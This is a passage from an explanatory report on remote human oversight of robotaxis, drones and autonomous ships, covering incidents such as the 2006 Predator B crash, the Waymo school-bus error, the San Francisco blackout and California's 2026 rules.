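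The drone would still have to detect and avoid other aircraft, and a remote pilot is too slow to do this for a large fleet. A drone at 60 mph and a light aircraft at 120 mph, approaching head-on from 2 km apart, would meet in 25 seconds. Operators in the DLR experiment took longer than that to handle even the simplest request. Onboard systems or the traffic software must therefore handle avoidance, and the pilot can at most supervise it. The US Government Accountability Office has reported gaps in the FAA's planning for this kind of encounter, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

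The final rule has missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by a presidential order. A government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed it, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The FAA sent the final text to the White House on 10 July, and it was still under review in early December, a few days before a separate deadline of 7 December set by Congress. FedScoop also reports that a Transportation Department official told a drone industry event that the rule will be very close to what is already public, so the proposal is probably a fair guide.

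### The Nogales crash

The best-documented failure of a handover between remote operators occurred on 25 April 2006, when a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence of events in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

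The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, while a border agent operated the camera from the other. Both consoles had the same levers, but one lever had a different function on each. On the flying console, its forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and its middle position cut off the fuel. On the camera console, the middle position locked the lens opening, and the lever normally stayed there.

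Shortly after 3 a.m., the pilot's lower screen went blank and came back frozen, so the pilot decided to move to the second console. The checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to those on the first before transferring control, with a second person in the other seat to help. The pilot was in a hurry, skipped the checklist and left a lever on the second console in the middle position. When control was transferred at 03:32:57, that lever position shut off the aircraft's fuel.

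An engine warning appeared four seconds later, low on the second console, among several other highlighted messages. The upper display, where a pilot would usually look for engine data, did not show any because a camera operator does not need it. A warning tone sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician in the room thought the satellite link had failed. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.

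The pilot and the technician thought the second console had frozen too, so they switched off the ground transmitter. This was reasonable given what they believed, because a Predator B that loses its link normally climbs and flies a preset route until someone reconnects. But this one had no engine power and could not climb. To save its battery, it had also begun to shut down equipment, including the satellite link, which the automatic ignition needed to work. Just afterwards, an instructor arrived from a nearby building and saw that the console's levers were in the wrong position, but the aircraft was already sinking out of radio range.

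About two minutes passed between the engine warning and the loss of all data. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, concluded that a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine.

The board cited the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor whom the agency had required to be in the room as probable causes. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier Predator whose console lacks this lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, and had not completed the training modules on handovers. But the design also made the error easy, so better training alone is a weak remedy. In 2004 a crew flying a similar drone for the US Coast Guard had cut off its fuel with the same lever when switching positions, though they restarted the engine.

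The stronger remedy is a design change proposed after the crash, which would block the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles disagree. Software can compare the positions instantly and isn't affected by time pressure. Remote driving should have the same check. If a remote driver takes over in the middle of a bend with the desk's steering wheel pointing straight ahead, and the car adopts that position, it will go straight instead of following the bend. The system should either block the transfer until the desk wheel matches the car's steering or keep the car's current steering angle until the driver has matched it. A strict block could prevent a needed transfer, because a failed console may no longer report its lever positions. In that case, the new console could start from the last commands the machine accepted.

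The crash also shows that a fallback can depend on the part that has failed, since the lost-link route assumed a working engine. The route's altitude was also out of date. Another pilot had set it to 9,000 feet at the start of the flight, and nobody had changed it, although the aircraft was operating at around 15,000 feet. Brettin and colleagues' criterion for remote driving is that a vehicle must be able to stop safely without its connection. To check that a vehicle meets it, a company has to test the stop in the conditions that would trigger it, including other faults that might occur at the same time.

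The crew had seen frozen screens before. A log listed 16 since the previous December, including two just before this flight. The technician had cleared those two by swapping circuit boards between the two consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the backup. The NTSB criticised the agency and General Atomics for accepting the freezes as routine.

It also recommended a backup pilot, because an emergency can quickly overload one person who copes well with ordinary flying. The need is greater when one pilot has 20 or 30 drones. While that pilot deals with one aircraft in trouble, someone else has to take over the rest, which adds a handover for each of them.

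### Ships and their control centres on shore

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, defines a remote operations centre as a place on shore from which people can operate some or all of a ship's functions. The code is printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A ship operated this way may still have a crew. For instance, officers on shore might steer it while engineers on board look after the engine.

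Under the code, every ship has an operational envelope, a description of its capabilities and limits. If one system fails but the ship stays inside the envelope, it is in a degraded state and may continue. If it can no longer stay inside, it should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operators. For example, a ship that loses one of its sensors might carry on with the others, but slow down and hold its position if it then loses its link to shore as well. Depending on the risk, the code calls for more than one independent fallback to be available at any time.

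A remote control centre for ships needs a separate certificate and minimum staffing document for each ship. If it operates several, the national authorities must also approve a common plan for keeping watch. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may reopen the approval. In a robotaxi control room with a large pooled queue, by contrast, one more taxi hardly changes the average wait. The ship rules are slower and more expensive, but they prevent a company from gradually giving its operators more to oversee without anyone checking.

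The code says operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control, but it doesn't specify how many minutes. They should also always be prepared to take over. This is hard for someone supervising several ships that have sailed for hours without incident, and Bainbridge's work gives reason to doubt that people can do it by watching alone. One human master, who may be on shore, remains responsible for each ship in every mode of operation.

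Few trial results are public. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits the container ship Zhi Fei with the first fully autonomous end-to-end cargo voyage. This shows that such a voyage is possible, but the Seoul figures show how much the word "autonomous" can leave out. Without a count of how often people on shore or on board stepped in, we can infer little about how many operators a fleet of such ships would need.

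The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a committee session in December 2026 is due to restart work on an experience-gathering phase. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

### What a machine can do while it waits

In the earlier surge example, a new request took six minutes to reach an operator. The same delay has very different consequences for other machines.

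| Machine | During a six-minute wait | What makes the wait dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi behind a parked van | Stands still | A fire engine that needs the lane |
| Pavement robot at the kerb | Stands still | Very little, unless it blocks the pavement |
| Pavement robot in mid-crossing | Stands in traffic or keeps going | The lights change within seconds |
| Small delivery drone | Hovers, circles, turns back or lands | Battery, weather, other aircraft |
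| Predator B with a working engine | Flies a preset route, for hours if necessary | It cannot land by itself and eventually runs out of fuel |
| Cargo ship at 12 knots | Travels 2.2 km if it does not slow down | Shallow water, other ships |

A ship that needs 1.5 km to stop from 12 knots would take about eight minutes at a steady rate of braking. A taxi can stay where it is once it reaches its minimal risk condition, but a stopped ship must actively hold its position against wind and current. Anchoring helps only where the water is shallow enough, and The Maritime Executive points out that a ship without a crew would need equipment that can lower and raise the anchor automatically or by remote control. A tug would also need a way to attach a line with nobody on deck to take it.

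These differences make the number of machines per operator a poor way to compare sectors. One pilot can supervise dozens of drones, even though a drone can't easily stop and wait for help, because the aircraft and the traffic software are supposed to handle everything urgent. This arrangement depends on the software being right, since no pilot could correct it in time. One person in Seoul can supervise 20 robots partly because a robot can easily wait at the kerb, which gives the person time to catch a mistake, provided the robot alerts them.

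Where waiting for an operator could be dangerous, the machine should request help while it can still wait safely. A pavement robot can do this at the kerb, and a delivery drone can often do it before launch, when waiting to resolve a doubtful weather report only delays the delivery. A ship has to request help much further ahead. If an operator takes six minutes to become free and three more to understand the situation, a ship travelling at 12 knots covers 3.3 km before the operator can make a decision. If the ship then needs 1.5 km to stop, it should request help at least 4.8 km before the hazard.

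## Incidents in which remote oversight failed or was overwhelmed

A machine can request help in time and still get the wrong answer. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote assistant answered its request incorrectly. In other incidents, operators had more requests than they could answer, or a car drove into danger before anyone could help.

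### A wrong answer about a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the encounter from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo, with nobody inside, was coming the other way on the undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop.

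Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Both explanations are unlikely because the agent was in the United States. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and its median latency within the United States is 150 milliseconds. The car had also stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the signals.

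The preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent said no. The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so the agent may have been answering only one part. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so a still image or a stuttering video might have shown them off. Or the agent may have seen other drivers pass the bus and assumed they were allowed to. The images the agent saw could help investigators choose between these explanations.

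Waymo had finished a software fix for similar violations eight weeks earlier. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces those violations to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and knew of 12 related traffic citations. The update removed one cause of these violations, but the January case shows that a remote agent's answer could also lead to one.

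In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations came after it (*The Straits Times*, "US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations"). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because the period includes several months of school, but a citation requires someone to have recorded the car. There is no public count of how many other violations followed an agent's answer, so the January error could be an exception or one of many.

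The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would be in 2027 or early 2028.

### What the onboard check can catch

According to Markey's office, every company it questioned gave an assurance that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but the wording of their letters varies. Waymo wrote only that its system "can" reject suggestions, while Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". However, a robotaxi can check advice only against what it perceives, which may differ from reality.

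The comparison works well for physical obstacles. If an assistant draws a path through a parked lorry, the car's sensors detect the lorry and the software can reject the path. In Austin, the lane past the bus was probably clear, so a path check would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might step out from around the bus. The car's only basis for rejecting the agent's answer was its own estimate of whether the bus's signals were active, and it had presumably asked because that estimate was uncertain.

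The software could still give its own estimate some weight. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, and agents misjudge such scenes 2 per cent of the time in either direction. The odds after a "No" are then

4 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.082

which is a 7.5 per cent chance that the signals are active. In the earlier example, an error was 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary wait. On that assumption, a car that has already stopped should move only if the chance of error is below 0.1 per cent. Even if a second agent independently said no, the chance would still be 0.17 per cent. The better choice is to wait for the bus to drive off.

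The result depends on the car's initial estimate of the chance that the signals were active. If that estimate had been only 5 per cent, a single "No" would have lowered it to 0.11 per cent, and driving on would have been almost justified. But this car had stopped for the bus, which suggests that its estimate was higher.

A simpler safeguard is to give the two answers different powers. A "Yes" could keep the car where it is, while a "No" would release it only if its own sensors showed no sign of flashing lights or a stop arm. Cars would wait unnecessarily behind some parked buses, but that seems acceptable. Applying such a strict check to every kind of advice, however, could leave cars stuck, because a car that can overrule a mistaken assistant can also overrule a correct one. After the San Francisco blackout, Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the stalled cars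 might have rejected everything their assistants recommended. Developers should therefore probably set the strictness separately for each type of question.

### Crashes with a remote driver in control

Remote drivers have also made mistakes. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi's automated driving system would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board requested support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, after a monitor asked for help with navigation, another remote operator took over and hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) describes both crashes and reports that Tesla told the federal government a remote person was also driving in a third, in Houston.

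The first two crashes happened in Austin with no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both cars were travelling just under the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey. The limit probably prevented worse damage, since a car at 30 mph has about 11 times the kinetic energy of one at 9 mph. But neither the limit nor the monitors on board prevented the collisions. A monitor who has just handed control to a remote driver may reasonably assume that the remote driver can see the fence.

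Shared control, in which onboard braking can overrule the remote driver, would address this kind of error more directly. A car with working sensors should be able to detect a fence and stop, even if the ADS could not work out where to go next.

Electrek sees a pattern in which the system gets stuck, a person takes over, and the person crashes. The three cases fit that description, but so would any crash during a remote takeover, because operators take over when a car needs help. Tesla does not disclose how often operators take over, so the crash rate is unknown. It would be alarming at three crashes in 100 takeovers but might compare well with ordinary parking at three in 100,000.

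### Too many questions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. According to a news report reposted by Lightsource, moments after the blackout began at 2:30 p.m., someone complained about a Waymo stalled at a junction where the traffic light had gone dark. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and he sent more messages over the next three hours (Mass Transit, *CA*, 2026). Waymo eventually suspended its service and announced at 7 p.m. the following day that it would resume.

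Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars then waited in traffic for an answer.

The number of crossings is hard to interpret without the number of failures. Waymo later disclosed that its cars had stalled 1,593 times. If all the stalls had been at dark signals, cars would have stalled on nearly one approach in five (1,593 out of 8,593). The true share was lower, because ordinary traffic caused some of the stalls. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it may count some cars more than once.

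In at least 63 cases, about 4 per cent of the stops, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. First responders moved at least two of these cars. The retrievals were a lot of work for field crews, who had to reach the cars through the same traffic jams. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

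The telephone line for first responders failed at the same time. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline should be a backup for when a car's own request for help goes unanswered. But a large outage causes a surge in both requests and calls, so a company needs separate staff for each.

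Waymo argues that the number of disabled traffic lights was one of the main causes of the gridlock. This is plausible, since Mary Ellen Carroll, director of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said the streets gridlocked just as the city went dark, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The stalled cars made the gridlock worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not cope with so many robotaxis needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The earlier queue calculations support this advice, since withdrawing cars after five minutes instead of thirty greatly reduces the backlog. Axios reported that Waymo declined in January to provide a timeline, so it is not possible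 to judge how late the company acted.

The software also contributed, because it required the cars to request confirmation and determined where they waited for an answer. Waymo's backlog explains why the answers were late, but not why some cars waited inside junctions. A car stopped in the middle of a junction can block traffic in every direction, instead of the one lane it would block if it asked before entering.

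Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, trained its hotline dispatchers further and introduced a form of triage for operational problems. At the city's hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. The added information about power cuts should help most in another blackout, but would probably do little after an earthquake (Koopman's example), when cars might encounter blocked roads and damaged buildings as well as dark traffic signals.

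### One car and an ambulance

A stalled robotaxi can cause trouble even without a surge in requests for remote help. Early on a Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo was picking up a passenger in Austin near the scene of a mass shooting that killed three people. It began a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what followed from a bystander's video.

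A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. The officer took about 30 more seconds to get into the driver's seat, then nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

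The officer followed the procedure in Waymo's training guide and each step worked, but clearing the road still took about a minute and a half, not counting the time before the officer arrived. Requests in the DLR experiment took about 43 seconds on average, so a remote assistant might have been quicker. Axios does not report whether the car had asked for help or whether an assistant had tried to move it. Either way, clearing the road depended on a police officer being nearby when the police had more urgent work.

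A car may also drive away from the people who come to move it, and an officer can't clear a road unless the car reliably stays put once someone has taken charge. In 2021, a Waymo stuck at traffic cones requested remote help, then drove off when the roadside crew approached. It got stuck again and drove off a second time before the crew disabled it (Vice).

### A stoppage across a whole fleet

The largest known stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said nobody was injured (Caixin Global, 2026).

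TechNode (2026) reports that passengers had trouble getting help because the emergency buttons in the cars failed and the company's hotlines were busy, and that some called the police. Several other vehicles rear-ended the stationary cars. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to get people out and did not finish until the early hours of the next morning.

Wuhan police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation the next day (The Express Tribune (2026)). The fault may have been in the cars' software, the company's servers or the connection between them, whereas in San Francisco the cars sent too many requests for help when street conditions changed. If the servers or the connection failed in Wuhan, remote operators could not have reached the cars, even with one operator for every three cars, the ratio that Chinese regulators once required.

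Adding staff would therefore not fix this kind of failure. Each car needs a way to leave the traffic lane without a connection, as Brettin and colleagues propose for remote driving, and passengers need an emergency button that does not depend on the system that has failed. A few weeks after the stoppage, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide, which prevented companies from expanding their fleets. The same weakness had already appeared in a smaller stoppage in San Francisco in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach.

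### Closed freeway lanes

Both the San Francisco surge and the school bus error began when a car detected that it needed help. The cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 apparently did not detect this, or at least did not stop to wait for an answer. The table draws on the recall reports and the accounts of them in Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

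| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway service, then recalled 3,871 vehicles in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November |
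| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the spring incidents to its ADS, which failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo does not mention a mistake by a remote agent. But besides the software update, the remedy includes changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. This suggests that agents could previously do less there than Waymo wanted.

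Accounts conflict over whether remote staff were involved in one Waymo ride on 18 May. The passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up for about 20 seconds along a construction lane, reaching 70 mph, while police followed. He told CBS News (*San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*) that nobody was picking up, and that a Waymo representative came on the line only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over. But SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) states that a second video he posted shows a remote operator taking over before the incident began.

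Both accounts could be true. The person who talks to passengers may not be the one who advises the car, and a passenger might read a message about remote assistance to mean that someone had taken control. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. If an assistant advised the car just before it entered the closed lane, the incident would resemble the school bus case more than one in which the car failed to request help. The public evidence does not settle this, and news accounts of the November incidents do not report whether remote staff played any part.

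The car's speed left a remote operator little time to help. At 70 mph, a car travels about 630 metres in 20 seconds and over 1.3 kilometres in the 43 seconds that an average request took in the DLR experiment. An operator can realistically prevent such an incident only before the car enters the lane. After that, the most useful power would be a single command to slow down and stop clear of the workers, which requires far less understanding of the scene than choosing a route.

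Someone watching the whole fleet might have done more. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on a single day, as did seven in the Bay Area a month later. If these entries were spread over several hours, a fleet manager who noticed the first could have closed that stretch of freeway to the other cars. Construction schedules could also have helped, since the Phoenix roadworks were planned in advance. Waymo's remedy includes better use of such information.

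The incidents nevertheless resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris. The officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it stayed behind them. The highway patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident (Police1, *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*).

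California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. Its restriction remains in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the restriction seems justified because the November incidents came after the company had already limited service, changed its software and resumed. It is unclear whether the June update helped. There were thirteen entries in the spring and eleven incidents in the autumn, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period.

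In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman uses the June recall to criticise what he calls quick fixes, and asks why Waymo did not treat them as recalls from the start. The school bus violations also continued after a fix. Both cases support his concern, although a repeated incident can have a new cause, such as a wrong answer from an agent.

Waymo filed a second recall in November, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal but then lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A remote assistant could interpret such a gesture well, but the answer would be out of date as soon as the officer changed the signal.

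### Collisions that leave no time to ask

In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped on top of her. It then dragged her to the side of the road (California Insider's *Driverless Cars in California Immune From Traffic Tickets Under Current Laws*). Later that month, California's regulator ruled that Cruise's cars were not safe for public operation, and the company paused its driverless service nationwide.

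No remote operator could have prevented the first impact. The second movement is more relevant to remote oversight, because the car had stopped and there was no urgent reason to move it. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further harm because the software evidently did not account for the person underneath.

Even a fast answer from a remote assistant might have come too late. A car pulling over at 7 mph covers about 6 metres in two seconds. Cruise said its assistants usually answered within three seconds, but they would still have had to understand the scene. If a rule kept the car in place after any contact with a person until someone had checked around and underneath it, assistants would not need to respond quickly.

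The order of events was better after another collision in January 2026. A 9-year-old ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit her. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the child walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

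The agent could not have helped the car brake. Participants in the DLR experiment took six to eight seconds just to accept a request, and a car at 17 mph travels at least 45 metres in that time. But the agent kept the stopped car from blocking the street, and moved it only after the collision had been reported. This is probably the most useful role for remote staff in a sudden crash, though it depends on the car staying still until they have looked.

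### When stopping is the hazard

**When Stopping Fails**, a survey from June 2026, collects incidents like these to argue that stopping is not always safe. The usual safety argument is based on the idea that a car that moves less puts fewer people at risk, which depends on everyone else being able to get around it. Its examples include the ambulance blocked in Austin, a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine, and robotaxis that pulled over in severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

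The argument is right about these cases, but the survey applies it too broadly. Several of the 11 entries in its table of "stopping incidents" involve cars that moved when they should have stopped, such as one that drove away from police officers and others that drove through emergency scenes. The survey also describes the Cruise collision as a sudden stop that caused more harm. According to California Insider, the car dragged the woman after it had stopped, so the case is better evidence for staying stopped.

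Smith proposes changing the definition of a minimal risk condition so that some stops no longer qualify. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for remote assistance, should arguably count as Level 3, where the automation relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4. Companies advertise their cars as Level 4, so the change would give them a reason to design the cars to wait in better places. It would also require a regulator to decide how a human driver would have behaved in each case, which is hard at a dark junction where human drivers are stuck too.

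Stops that are harmless on most days can become dangerous when many cars stop at once. During the San Francisco blackout, at least three of the 1,593 stops, or about one in 530, hindered emergency services. At that rate, a fleet with five such stops a day might go months without blocking an ambulance, but a fleet with more than 1,500 in one day would very likely block at least one. The risk per stop is probably even lower on an ordinary day, because a blackout also increases the number of emergencies.

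The survey recommends that cars learn to recognise police officers, follow spoken instructions and accept remote guidance when the onboard rules do not fit the situation. These abilities would have helped in Austin, where people were shouting at the car to move. But remote guidance is the least reliable of the three in a citywide emergency, because the queue for operators is longest when the cars most need to move. Cars therefore have to be able to recognise a siren and clear a junction without an operator.

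### How often operators prevent harm

Incident reports show how failures can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often they do. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, which Koopman notes is the main reason so many of the reports came from there. In Atlanta, someone had to see a robotaxi pass a bus for it to be reported. Differences between the two cities' reports may therefore be due more to the cameras than to how the robotaxis drove.

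The school bus case also lacks a fair comparison with human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the violation was not unique to automated cars. Koopman estimates that Waymo's record with school buses may be about ten times worse than human drivers' record, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. His estimate doesn't separate errors by the software from errors by the people advising it.

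Crash statistics have the same limitation. Waymo says its cars are in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. That figure covers the cars and their remote staff together, so it doesn't show how many crashes, if any, the staff prevented.

Suppose remote agents answer 10,000 questions about school buses in a year, and 20 of their answers lead to violations. The public would see those 20 violations but not how many the cars would have committed on their own. The agents would have prevented 180 violations if that number were 200, but added 15 if it were five.

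## What rules and audits require, and what outsiders can check

Regulators could require companies to report four especially useful figures that incident reports leave out: how often vehicles request help, how often the operator's answer is wrong, how long vehicles wait, and how many requests a control room can handle in a surge. None of the main rules for road vehicles makes all four public.

### California

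California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants of test vehicles, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial fleets. The rules define both jobs roughly as J3016 does. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department adopted these definitions after companies objected that its draft did not match industry standards.

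| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | One for each person | None |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certificate for each type of task | Certificate for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must explain how it limits fatigue; heavy trucks have legal limits on hours | No requirement |

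In California, Tesla's operators would need the driver's permit to move a car remotely, even below 10 mph, because the definition covers any part of the driving task at any speed. The definition might also cover Waymo's tool for creeping out of a freeway lane.

The regulations that set lighter rules for remote assistants also require that an assistant be able to stop a vehicle in its path and keep it there, or make it move as an emergency official directs. Wolf and colleagues would call this remote intervention. Lighter rules make sense if assistants only advise, but a tired assistant who stops a car in the wrong place can cause a crash, so it is hard to see why the fatigue rules cover only remote drivers. Aurora's remote staff, who work 12-hour shifts, only give advice, so they would face no limit on their hours.

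The DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence is valid for this work. Waymo can therefore keep using assistants in the Philippines.

California requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available, but sets no minimum number of operators. The company's safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, must also describe what triggers a request, the response times, and the average and maximum latency. The DMV can therefore learn much of what the seven companies would not tell Senator Markey. The public may learn much less, because companies can redact trade secrets if they justify each redaction, and only the redacted version is open to public records requests.

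Rules for emergencies took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person answering must know the vehicle's situation. The same limit applies when an official uses the voice link on the vehicle. Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that vehicles must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. The rules set no deadline for the last vehicle to leave, and a car stuck inside the area may still need an operator.

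The 30-second rule is the easiest to check from outside, because a dispatcher can time the wait. The dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold during the San Francisco blackout waited more than 100 times the new limit. But no rule limits how long a vehicle may wait for an assistant. In a surge, a company could comply by moving staff from vehicle requests to the telephone, which would lengthen the queue of stopped cars.

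Companies had 120 days to prepare for a new report on immobilised vehicles, which puts its start in late August 2026. The report covers when and where each vehicle stopped, how long it stood still, and what the company tried before someone moved it. It also records whether the vehicle blocked emergency services and whether another of the company's vehicles was stuck within 50 metres. San Francisco's emergency planners had asked for much of this information.

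A stop counts in the new DMV report only if the vehicle cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes until an assistant answers, then drives on, apparently does not count. The report might therefore have listed only the stops that required retrieval by hand during the blackout, about 4 per cent of Waymo's total. However, the form includes an option for vehicles moved by an assistant's command, which suggests that the DMV may intend a broader meaning. It should say so, because otherwise the report will miss most of the delay that slow answers cause.

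California has also ended its disengagement reports. The DMV concluded that they gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The replacement reports cover system failures after which a test driver on board took over. They better measure how often the software fails, but they leave out requests to remote staff. Staffing models by Goodall and by Daw and colleagues were based on the old reports, a poor substitute for data on these requests. Researchers have now lost that substitute and still lack the request data.

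The DMV, which previously could only suspend or revoke a permit, can now also reduce a fleet in a particular area, exclude types of road, shorten operating hours, or require a person on board. The freeway ban on Waymo in November was one such restriction. The DMV could also limit the number of vehicles in a district until the company shows that its operators could cope with a power cut.

Since 1 July, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to companies, but the California State Assembly points out that a notice carries no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it within 72 hours.

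### Germany

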